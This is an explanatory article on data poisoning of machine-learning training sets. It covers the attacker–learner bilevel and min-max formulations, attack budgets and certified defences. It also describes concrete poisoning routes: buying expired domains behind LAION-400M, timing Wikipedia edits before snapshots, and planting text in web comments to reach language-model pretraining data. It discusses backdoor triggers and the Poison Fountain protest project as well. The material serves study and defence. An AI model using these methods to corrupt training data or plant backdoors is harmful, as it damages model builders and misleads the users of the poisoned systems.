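# Data poisoning of machine-learning training sets: the min-max threat model in supervised learning, reinforcement learning and control

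## What a training set is and how an attacker reaches it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data to make the system serve the attacker's purposes. The attacker only has to change some of the examples and wait for the unsuspecting owner to train on them, without breaking into the system itself. Researchers usually study this as a game between an attacker, who may change the data up to a stated limit, and a learner, the procedure that turns a training set into a model. The game has the same outline whether the learner produces a spam filter, a language model or the controller of a machine.

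### Training, loss and error

The owner of a spam filter collects a thousand emails and labels each one as spam or legitimate. These labeled emails are the training set, and each one is an example. Software turns each email into a list of numbers $x$ that counts how often each word in a vocabulary occurs, and writes the label as $y=+1$ for spam and $y=-1$ for legitimate mail. A simple model multiplies each count by a weight for that word and adds up the results to get a score $f_\theta(x)$. It classifies the email as spam if the score is positive. The weights are the model's parameters, written together as $\theta$. Training means choosing parameters that make the model do well on the examples, whether it has one parameter per word, like this filter, or billions, like a large language model.

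To make "do well" precise, the learner uses a loss, a penalty $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ that is small when the model gets an example right and grows as the model gets it more badly wrong. A common choice is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f_\theta(x))$. Under it a spam email with a score of 3 costs nothing, one with a score of 0.2 costs 0.8, and one with a score of −2 costs 3. Training on $n$ examples then means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss:

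$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Real learners often add a penalty on large weights, and with large neural networks they only get near a minimum, but the formula is still the right way to think about training.

The training error is the share of training examples that the finished model gets wrong. The test error is the same share on new examples not used in training. The owner cares about the test error, because the filter has to sort future mail, but can only minimise loss on mail already collected. Good performance on the training examples carries over to new ones if both come from the same source. Poisoning breaks that condition, and it can do so without raising the training error, because a model may fit poisoned data well.

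For example, suppose that 500 of the thousand emails are spam, and that the word "meeting" occurs in 5 of these (1%) and in 15 of the 500 legitimate ones (3%). The filter will treat the word as mild evidence that a message is legitimate. Now a spammer sends 20 junk messages that contain the word, and the owner correctly marks them as spam. The word now occurs in 25 of 520 spam messages (4.8%), so it has become evidence of spam. The attacker controls about 2% of the enlarged training set and has not falsified any labels. A message that contains many ordinary words shifts all of them towards being evidence of spam at once.

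### Poisoning and altered inputs

A spammer can also leave the training set alone and reword a message until the trained filter lets it through. Researchers call this evasion, and the reworded message an adversarial example. Evasion affects only that message and doesn't change the filter's parameters. Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the parameters, so it can affect the filter's verdict on mail the attacker never sees. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) specifies that poisoning in the strict sense assumes the attacker doesn't alter later inputs. The same paper identifies the most exposed systems as those that keep learning in operation or are retrained on data collected during operation, and spam filters are among them.

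Some attacks, such as backdoor attacks, need both steps. The attacker plants a behaviour in the model during training, then activates it after deployment by adding a chosen signal, called the trigger, to an input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) therefore sorts attacks by whether they require access to the model's inputs after deployment.

People also use "poisoning" more loosely. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-written search answers wrongly reported that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traced this partly to a Reddit group, r/poisonai, whose members had been spreading a false story that the vice president had died of the disease, and partly to the AI confusing its sources. Search tools of this kind fetch pages when a user asks a question and summarise them, so the story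 most likely entered at that point. If so, no training data was involved and deleting the pages would fix the error, whereas a model trained on poisoned pages keeps its parameters after the pages are deleted.

### From malicious errors to a single bad point

Theorists studied data poisoning before it became a security concern. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, with no particular attacker in mind, asked what a learner can still achieve when an adversary who may know everything about the learner supplies some fraction of its examples. Theorists later derived hard limits on accuracy from a family of noise models that includes his "malicious errors."

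In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between a spam filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it, an attack known as evasion. Two years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out a taxonomy that also covered attacks on training data. They called an attack "causative" if it works through influence over the training data and "exploratory" if it leaves training alone and, for instance, probes the finished system. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, credit Barreno's group with introducing poisoning attacks. That credit seems fair for poisoning as a problem in computer security, but less so for the underlying idea.

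In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group then tried the attack on a real program, SpamBayes, a widely used filter that relies on word statistics much like those in the example above. An attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. A narrower version kept chosen emails from reaching the victim by training the filter to treat words likely to appear in them as signs of spam. Ordinary use of the filter created the weakness, since anyone can email a stranger and the stranger's filter will learn from the message.

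The attacks on SpamBayes relied on a good guess about which words to include. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated the poison instead. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as it can between them, and the position of that boundary depends smoothly on the training points near it. An attacker can therefore work out how a small movement of one added point will shift the boundary, and keep moving the point in whichever direction raises the error. In their experiment, the learner trained on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The attacker added a real image with the wrong label and adjusted its pixels step by step, so that a 7 slowly straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs shown in the paper, this single point raised the error from between 2 and 5% to between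 15 and 20%, far more than the mislabelled image had before the adjustments. The training set was tiny and the results varied a good deal from run to run, so the percentages do not transfer to larger systems, but the method did, and much of the later literature refines this treatment of choosing poison as an optimization problem.

### Routes into the data

All this assumes that the attacker can get data into the training set, most directly by submitting it. Spam filters learn from the mail people send, recommendation systems from ratings that anyone with an account can give, and malware detectors from samples that arrive at public repositories and decoy machines. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to produce abuse within a day of its launch by talking to it. In federated learning, where many phones or other devices train on their own data and send only the results to a central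 server, a dishonest participant fully controls its local examples and their labels.

Sensor readings are a less studied case. Goldblum and colleagues describe crowd-sensing systems, which collect measurements from people carrying smartphones and try to work out which contributors are reliable. Researchers have built two attacks that damage the collected data despite these checks. Where the data is a recorded log, such as a record of a machine's motion or a robot's actions and their outcomes, an attacker needs access to the sensor while it records or to the file afterwards. Getting that access is harder than sending an email, but the engineer who later trains on the log may have no independent record to compare it with.

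Poisoning a model that learns from the web is difficult because the attacker does not know which pages will end up in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) objected that a large literature assumes the attacker has access to the data, and they looked for ways to get it. One way exploits how researchers share large image collections. A dataset such as LAION-400M contains no images, only some 400 million web addresses with captions, so everyone who trains on it downloads the images again. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one decides what the next downloader receives from it. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, cost $60 a year.

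Carlini and colleagues bought such domains for ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned during the study. To test whether such a small share would matter, they replaced images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. Replacing a thousand images, 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of attempts. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier, real attack of this kind and found none.

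To block this route, the publisher of the list can add a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets have since added hashes. The check also discards harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals, mostly because websites resize and recompress pictures.

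Model builders train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied, including vandalism that an editor removed minutes later. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make edits just before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the edit history alone that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. The estimate leaves out the bans and rate limits that would surely have stopped anyone who tried this on that scale.

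Neither method reaches the general run of web pages, from which most of a language model's training text comes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered reader comments as a way in. They estimated the chance that a comment would survive from a web page to the training set as a product of three measured shares. In a sample of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When they substituted their own text for existing comments in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of it came through the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters that model builders use to remove poor material:

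$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Online advertisements, which Graf and colleagues tested for comparison, always fail because their content does not appear in the extracted text. They note that 0.13% of a web crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to one recent training set (0.067%). That comparison overstates the attacker's reach because it assumes a comment on every page that has room for one and ignores moderators, logins and spam filters. The number of poisoned documents that an attack on a language model requires matters more. If a few hundred are enough, an attacker could supply them by attempting a few hundred thousand pages.

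### Poison Fountain

Around the start of 2026, a group of protesters openly began the kind of poisoning that the researchers had only simulated. Their project, Poison Fountain, generates an endless supply of flawed text and code and asks website owners to pass it on to the crawlers that gather training data for AI companies. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and states that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous member told *The Register* that those involved work for large American AI companies.

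Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the first measurements in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of those, 68% contained a real defect, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. A public pipeline for preparing training data accepted 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of text accepted ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline.

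A very small amount of Poison Fountain's output has also reached Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. The archive held 14 of its documents from the first half of 2026, all from the developer's own address, and nothing from the one independent site that Zhang and colleagues could examine. It is unknown whether Poison Fountain has harmed any model, because Zhang and colleagues did not train one on the material, and AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect or what their private filters remove. Fourteen documents of assorted errors, with no common message or trigger, would be unlikely to cause noticeable damage, but the material may also have gone elsewhere.

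### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the classical model knows far more than the protesters, who cannot see the learners they are targeting. Biggio and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew the learning algorithm, could draw new examples from the same source as the learner, and had the learner's actual training data. They assumed access to the training data despite calling this "generally, an unrealistic assumption".

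One reason to assume that the attacker has full knowledge comes from cryptography, where designers since the nineteenth century have worked on the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Methods leak, employees leave, and many learners run on public software or start from public models. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may stop working without its owner noticing. Biggio and colleagues added that assuming full knowledge gives a worst-case analysis, and that an attacker without the training set can often assemble a substitute from the same source and use it to prepare the poison.

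An attack designed on the substitute does not always work on the victim's model. Goldblum and colleagues report that one well-known family of attacks on image classifiers, which places poisoned images close to the target in the model's internal representation, becomes brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings. But they also describe two later methods, MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, that succeeded against Google's commercial AutoML service, whose workings the attackers could not inspect. Not knowing the model makes an attack harder and sometimes defeats it, but defenders should not rely on this.

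Not knowing the data may be the greater handicap for an attacker on the web. The attacker Graf and colleagues consider cannot choose which pages a crawler visits or which documents survive filtering. This attacker therefore cannot place a carefully computed point in the training set, as the attacker of 2012 did, and can only post many copies of a text and hope that some are included.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is therefore much safer when proving that a defense works than when demonstrating an attack. A learner that provably withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands attackers who know less. But a successful attack by someone who holds the entire training set does not show that an outsider could succeed with a substitute for that data.

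## The attack as a two-level optimization problem

An attacker who knows both the clean data and the learning algorithm can predict what model the learner will produce from any poisoned training set. Choosing the poison is then an optimization problem, in which the attacker looks for the change that best serves their goal among those they can make. For a very simple learner, one can solve this problem by hand.

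### A hundred readings

Suppose a learner collects 100 sensor readings between 0 and 1, half of them 0.4 and half 0.6, and reports their mean, 0.500. An attacker wants to make the reported mean as high as possible and can add five readings, which must also lie between 0 and 1. The poison rate $\varepsilon$ is then 5% of the clean data, or 4.8% of the enlarged set.

The clean readings add up to 50. If the attacker's five add up to $S$, the learner reports

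$$\theta'=\frac{50+S}{105}.$$

This grows with $S$, so the attacker should make every reading as large as the range allows. Five readings of 1.0 give 55/105, or 0.524.

Without the range limit, the attacker has no best choice, because a larger reading always has a larger effect. Five readings of 1,000 give 5,050/105, about 48. The attacker adds the same number of readings in both cases, so nearly all of the protection comes from the limit on their values.

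Reporting a mean is a form of training. The mean is the number $\theta$ that minimizes the sum of squared distances $(x-\theta)^2$ to the readings, so it is what a model with a single parameter learns under a squared loss.

### The general problem

Other attacks on training data have the same parts. Write $D$ for the clean training set and $D'$ for the poisoned one. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D'\in B(D)} J(\theta')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta'\in\arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;D').$$

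The budget set $B(D)$ contains every training set that the attacker could produce from $D$. In the sensor example, it contains every list of the original 100 readings plus five more between 0 and 1. The learner minimises $L(\theta;D')$, usually the loss on $D'$ plus a penalty on large parameters, to obtain the trained parameters $\theta'$. $J$ scores those parameters from the attacker's point of view. In the example, $J(\theta')$ is $\theta'$, the reported figure.

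*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) stated the problem in roughly this generality. The problem is two-level, or bilevel, because the learner's optimization sits inside the attacker's. The attacker controls $D'$ but can influence $\theta'$ only through the learner's training. In the example, a formula for the mean replaced training and left an easy one-level problem. Most learners have no such formula, so to compare two candidate poisons, an attacker has to train a model on each or estimate the outcome. Two-level problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known efficient method solves all of them.

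The formula has $\theta'\in$ rather than $\theta'=$ because several settings of the parameters may minimise the training loss equally well. The attacker must then make an assumption about which one the learner will return. Mei and Zhu's formula resolves ties in the attacker's favour, which optimization theorists call the optimistic convention. The pessimistic convention resolves them against the attacker. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) applies the optimistic convention to an attacker who shifts the recorded outcomes in a regression dataset.

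Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that an example belongs to a class. With a penalty on the squared size of the weights, its training problem has exactly one minimum, so each poisoned set leads to exactly one model. A neural network's training problem is not guaranteed to have a single minimum, and training usually stops at a local one. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) therefore accepts both exact and approximate minima as the learner's reply.

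### The order of moves

Poisoning is what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the action and responds. The attacker leads and the learner follows. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), the attacker sees $n$ clean examples and adds $\varepsilon n$ more, and the learner trains on all of them. To choose those examples well, the attacker has to predict how the learner will respond, so the attacker's optimization problem contains the learner's training problem.

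Mei and Zhu assume that the learner is unaware of the changes to the training data, so its "best reply" is whatever its usual training returns.

Evasion reverses the order because it happens after training. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) makes the learner the leader and looks for a classifier that anticipates the adversary's changes. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model of the contest between spammers and spam filters relied on an equilibrium in which both sides move at once.

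Lu and colleagues also measured how much the order of moves matters. They computed poison for three classifiers of handwritten digits, each time adding 3% to the clean training set. With the attacker as leader, the poison lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, by 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.47 with the defender as leader. For logistic regression, the drops were 2.79 and 2.56 points. They conclude that a model is more robust if its defender moves first. But in both cases they then trained a new model from scratch on the poisoned data, so the learner still moved last. The experiment therefore seems to compare two ways of preparing poison, of which the more effective one takes the retraining into account.

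### What the attacker wants

An attacker who changes $J$ and leaves the rest of the problem alone gets a different kind of attack.

| Attack | The score $J(\theta')$ that the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | The average loss on clean examples |
| Targeted | $-\ell(\theta';x_t,y_{\text{adv}})$, where $x_t$ is one chosen input and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong answer that the attacker wants for it |
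| Subpopulation | Minus the average loss on a chosen group of inputs, each paired with the attacker's answer |
| Backdoor | Minus the average loss on inputs that carry the trigger, each paired with the attacker's answer, and minus the average loss on clean examples |
| Chosen model | $-\lVert\theta'-\theta^*\rVert^2$, where $\theta^*$ are the parameters that the attacker wants |

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker has to choose which clean examples to measure harm on. Steinhardt and colleagues define harm as the expected loss on future examples, which nobody can compute exactly. Lu and colleagues instead measure the loss on a held-out sample, and Costa and colleagues measure it on the clean training set. An attacker can also have a goal other than causing errors. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a "sponge" attack that makes a model slower to answer.

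In a targeted attack, the learner minimises the loss on the training set, and the attacker chooses poison to minimise the trained model's loss on $(x_t,y_{\text{adv}})$. Goldblum and colleagues write this as one minimisation subject to another, which can be called a min-min problem. The two aims need not conflict, because a large model can fit its training data and still give the attacker's answer on one input. An attacker who wants to hide can also include accuracy on ordinary inputs in the objective, as in one formulation reviewed by Cinà and colleagues. They also point out that an attacker often cannot fix the target input exactly. For example, a picture of a particular stop sign depends on the camera and the light, so the attacker prepares the poison using sample pictures and hopes that it will work on new ones.

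A subpopulation attack targets a whole group of inputs, such as all those that share certain features. One method that Cinà and colleagues describe finds the groups by matching features or by clustering. It takes less computation than a full two-level attack but works better on some groups than on others.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker can either fix in advance the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, or treat it as another variable to optimise.

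In Mei and Zhu's main examples, the attacker chooses the model that training should produce. One example uses 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for good or poor quality. The fictitious attacker wants a support vector machine to predict quality almost entirely from alcohol. Mei and Zhu computed the weights of such a model, set them as $\theta^*$, and adjusted the measurements until training produced them. By their measure of effort, this took 370 units of change, compared with 515 for a simpler method that altered each wine separately. They got the idea from research on teaching, where the same calculation lets a well-meaning teacher design lessons that lead a student to $\theta^*$.

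The learner can also produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward in a poisoned model of its environment, and the attacker wants that policy to earn as little as possible in the real environment. An attacker with a particular policy in mind would instead score how closely the learner's policy matches it.

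### Most harm or least change

The problem so far fixes a budget and asks for the most harm. An attacker with a definite goal may prefer to fix the harm and ask for the cheapest way to reach it. If $c(D',D)$ is the cost of turning $D$ into $D'$, the two problems are

$$\max_{D'} J(\theta')\ \text{ subject to }\ c(D',D)\le b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{D'} c(D',D)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\theta')\ge g.$$

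If the greatest possible harm is known for every budget $b$, the budget needed to reach a goal $g$ is the smallest one at which that harm is at least $g$. But an attack that does the most harm within a given budget does not always solve the matching least-change problem, or the reverse.

In the sensor example, suppose the size of an attack is the number of readings it adds. Five readings of 1.0 move the mean to 0.524, the most that five can do. Four can move it only to 54/104, or 0.519, so five is also the smallest number that reaches 0.524, and this attack solves both problems. If the goal is 0.52 instead, the attacker still needs five readings, but five of 0.92 are enough. They solve the least-change problem without being the most harmful five, because raising the budget from four to five lifts the highest reachable mean from 0.519 to 0.524, which is more than the goal requires.

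The reverse failure occurs where the curve is flat. Once a targeted attack has got a chosen email past the filter, more poison may gain nothing. If the score only records whether the email gets through, a successful attack that uses the whole budget gets the top score, even though it may use far more poison than the goal requires. Each problem's solutions are guaranteed to solve the other only if the greatest possible harm rises continuously with the budget and never levels off.

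Mei and Zhu solve a least-change problem exactly for a linear regression. Their data record how many days of ice Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, had in each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by removing the downward slope. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record slightly, taking five days from 1900, adding five to 2000, and changing the years between in proportion. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by roughly 170 days, which anyone who looked at the data would notice.

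*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) also addresses how much change a goal requires, by proving a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed to force a given model on the learner. It presents an attack that brings the learner's model closer to that target as the number of poisoned examples grows, if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and the training includes a suitable penalty. As Costa and colleagues note, these results do not show how an attacker with a fixed number of examples can do the most damage.

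Many attacks subtract a multiple of the cost from the score instead of fixing a budget or a goal. Any solution of this penalised problem also does the most harm possible for its cost. The converse can fail when a small budget achieves almost nothing and a larger one suddenly succeeds. The penalised attacker may then either do nothing or carry out the complete attack, whatever the size of the penalty, and never choose the best attack for a budget in between. Cinà and colleagues call a penalty "basically equivalent" to a hard limit, with suitable settings, for one family of attacks on image classifiers, which is a reasonable working assumption but not a general rule.

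### When the problem is truly min-max

Researchers often call poisoning a min-max problem. The name is exact only if the attacker's score is the learner's own training objective, so that the attacker raises the very number that the learner lowers. The two levels then merge into

$$\max_{D'\in B(D)}\min_{\theta} L(\theta;D').$$

Game theorists call such a contest zero-sum. An indiscriminate attack is similar but usually not exactly zero-sum, because the learner's loss includes the poisoned examples and the attacker's score does not. The learner may also minimise a penalty on large weights, which doesn't matter to the attacker, so Costa and colleagues include it only in the learner's problem.

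Even for the sensors, this difference changes the best attack. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to all the readings, which is 1.000 for the clean data. Suppose the attacker wants to maximise this sum after the learner has trained on all 105 readings. Five readings of 1.0 raise it to 2.190. Three readings of 1.0 and two of 0 raise it to 2.248, which is the maximum. But this mixed poison moves the mean only to 0.505, while five readings of 1.0 move it to 0.524. The mixed poison does better in the min-max game because the learner cannot fit readings at both extremes, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel out.

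Lu and colleagues found a similar gap on the handwritten digits. Poison computed for the attacker's real objective, the loss on held-out clean images, lowered the accuracy of the three classifiers by 1.11 to 2.79 percentage points. Poison computed for the min-max problem lowered one classifier's accuracy by 0.02 points and slightly raised the accuracy of the other two. Both problems are too hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so some of the difference may come from the methods used to solve them.

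The min-max problem is more useful to defenders. If the attacker can only add examples and losses are never negative, the loss on the clean examples cannot exceed the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Therefore

$$\max_{D'\in B(D)} \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta';x,y)\ \le\ \max_{D'\in B(D)}\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $\theta'$ minimises the total loss on $D'$. Steinhardt and colleagues use the right-hand side as a ceiling on the damage. To apply the ceiling to future examples, they also assume that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that their defence, which discards outliers before training, removes little that matters.

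For the sensors, the left side is 1.057 and the right side is 2.248. The upper bound holds, but it is far above the actual damage because the mean fits the poisoned examples badly. The bound is tighter when the model fits them well.

In a true min-max problem, the attacker never does worse by moving second. If the learner had to commit to a figure before seeing the poison, its best choice would be 0.5, and the attacker could then raise the sum to 2.250 instead of 2.248. Steinhardt and colleagues show that, for convex losses and a fixed rule for discarding outliers, this advantage becomes negligible on large datasets, so they can swap the order of moves to make the upper bound easier to compute. When the attacker and learner optimize different quantities, the attacker may do better by moving first.

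### A defender who chooses the learning rule

All of this assumes a fixed learner, whose procedure stays the same whether or not there is an attack. That procedure can include a defence. For example, if the sensors' owner uses software that drops readings outside the range 0 to 1 and averages the rest, an attacker who knows this solves the two-level problem for that procedure.

An owner who expects an attack can instead choose the procedure with the attacker's response in mind. If $A$ is a learning rule and $A(D')$ the model that it returns, the owner solves

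$$\min_{A}\ \max_{D'\in B(D)} J(A(D')).$$

If the rule trains by minimising a loss, the problem now has three levels: the owner picks the rule, the attacker picks the poison, and training produces the parameters. If the owner's only aim is to keep the attacker's score $J$ low, the upper two levels form a true min-max problem, whatever loss the learner trains on.

For the sensors, let $J$ be the distance between the reported figure and the clean mean of 0.5. With the range limit, the attacker can move the mean by 0.024. The median does worse here, although it is the textbook choice for resisting outliers. After a single reading of 1.0 is added, the median is the 51st reading in order, which is 0.6, so it moves by 0.1. Without the range limit, the median still moves by only 0.1, but the attacker can move the mean arbitrarily far. Which of the two rules is better therefore depends on the budget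 set. Dropping readings outside the range and averaging the rest limits $J$ to 0.024 in both cases.

A rule that ignores the data and always reports 0.5 would beat all of these, but it would be useless if the sensors measured anything else. The owner therefore has to judge a rule on many possible clean datasets, not just the one at hand.

In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) study an owner who chooses only the strength of the penalty on large weights. The owner trains on the poisoned data but sets the penalty by checking the result on a small set of trusted examples. Earlier researchers had kept the penalty constant during the attack and found the learner very easy to damage. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the penalty adapt, the attack did less damage, and the chosen penalty grew with the share of poisoned data.

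Their formula puts the owner's choice before the attacker's, although an owner who tunes the penalty on trusted examples does so after the poison has arrived. In practice, they adjust both choices together and look for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The order of moves doesn't matter at such a point, but their gradient methods can stop at a saddle point that is only local. The approach also depends on the trusted examples, because an owner who tuned the penalty on poisoned data would give the attacker a second thing to influence.

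## How much the attacker may change

In the sensor example, the attacker could only add five readings between 0 and 1. Someone with access to the stored log could instead overwrite or delete five readings, and someone who can tamper with the sensor could slightly change all hundred. Each kind of access gives a different budget set $B(D)$. Papers often state the budget as a single percentage, but 5% of the readings can move the mean by 0.005 or by 0.030, depending on what the attacker may do with them.

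### Adding, deleting and replacing points

The simplest budgets count points. An attacker who can only add to $n$ clean points chooses from

$$B(D)=\{D\cup P:\ \lvert P\rvert\le\varepsilon n\},$$

where $P$ is the set of added points. Steinhardt and colleagues use this budget because many systems constantly collect product reviews, insurance claims and other data from outsiders, whereas an attacker who wants to change stored data must break into the system first. Their $\varepsilon$ is a share of the clean data. The poison's share of the whole training set is smaller:

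$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{n+\varepsilon n}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Five readings added to 100 therefore make up 4.8% of the result. Steinhardt and colleagues also test a rate of 30%, which comes to 23% of the result. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, define $\varepsilon$ as a share of the final set instead, so their attacker may add $n\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ points. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives 1% of the training set as a typical budget, and at that size the two definitions differ by only 0.01 percentage points.

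The budgets for deletion and replacement are

$$\{D\setminus R:\ \lvert R\rvert\le\varepsilon n\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\{(D\setminus R)\cup P:\ \lvert P\rvert=\lvert R\rvert\le\varepsilon n\},$$

where $R$ is the set of removed points. Deletion models someone who can get records withdrawn or suppressed, and replacement models someone with write access to the file. Learning theorists call replacement "nasty noise", and it has its own limit on the accuracy a learner can reach.

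Replacing five readings of 0.4 with 1.0 raises the sum of the readings from 50 to 53 and the mean by 0.030. Adding five readings of 1.0 raises the mean by 0.024, and deleting five readings of 0.4 raises it by only 0.005, to 48/95. Deletion has less effect here because the attacker can only remove ordinary readings, each 0.1 below the mean, while a new reading can be 0.5 above it.

Replacement looks stronger than addition only if one replacement counts as one change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts insertions and deletions separately, so a replacement or a changed label counts as two changes. Five replacements then count the same as ten additions, and ten added readings of 1.0 move the mean by 0.045. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the paper's method can guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images against more than 500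 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the same guarantee holds against nine insertions or deletions, which covers only four replacements.

An attacker may need only a handful of replacements if the dataset is small. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that classify a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time, which serve as the training set. The attacker replaces one to five of those rows with wrongly labelled copies of the target row. As a control, the experiment repeats each attack with correctly labelled copies, so any difference must come from the label.

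All these budgets let the attacker choose which points to change. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from noise by that choice and the fixed budget. In a noise model, the adversary can tamper only with examples selected at random as they arise. If each reading had a 5% chance of being selected, the attacker would get five on average, but about half of them would be 0.6s. The expected gain from replacing them with 1.0 would drop from 0.030 to 0.025.

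A count also doesn't specify whether the attacker sees the clean data before choosing the poison. In an artificial example from Blanc and colleagues, a procedure tests whether the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses is divisible by 100. Someone who sees the tosses can decide the answer by changing a few of them, while someone who can only bias the coin beforehand has almost no influence. But for attackers who add points, Blanc and colleagues prove that a learner can remove the advantage of seeing the data by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. The size of this larger sample has to grow with the logarithm of the number of different values a point can take. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves the same result within a broader framework.

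### Changing only the labels

A company that pays outsiders to label its images exposes the labels to attack but not the images. If $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ their clean labels, an attacker who can change at most $k$ labels chooses from

$$B(D)=\{(X,y'):\ \lVert y'-y\rVert_0\le k\},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, state their budget this way. For each test input, they look for the largest $k$ at which no choice of flips changes the prediction.

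An attacker who can change only labels can plant a backdoor as well as reduce accuracy. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker does this by flipping 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%) and leaving the images unchanged. This attacker knows the trigger and can train other models on the same images to choose which labels to flip.

Flipping one label can achieve more than adding one example. In the spam filter's thousand emails, the word "meeting" occurred in 5 of 500 spam messages and 15 of 500 legitimate ones. A spammer has to add 11 spam messages containing the word to turn it into evidence of spam. An attacker who controls the labels can do the same by relabeling six legitimate messages that contain "meeting" as spam, because each flip adds the word to one class and removes it from the other. Levine and Feizi count each flip as two changes, so the six flips amount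 to 12 changes and the 11 added messages to 11, which makes the two attacks about equally large.

A budget stated as a percentage can also amount to very few labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify the items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, and tests budgets of 5% and 10% of the labels. It compares its guarantees with those of LabelCert, an earlier exact method that can handle only 20 to 40 labels in total, of which 5% is one or two.

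### Moving each point a limited distance

An attacker who fears discovery may prefer to alter many points slightly. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, let the attacker change at most $k$ points, each within the limits

$$\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le r,\qquad \lVert y_i'-y_i\rVert\le\nu.$$

Here $r$ limits how much the attacker can change a point's features, and $\nu$ limits how much the attacker can change its label. If $r=0$, the attacker can change only labels, and if $\nu=0$, only features.

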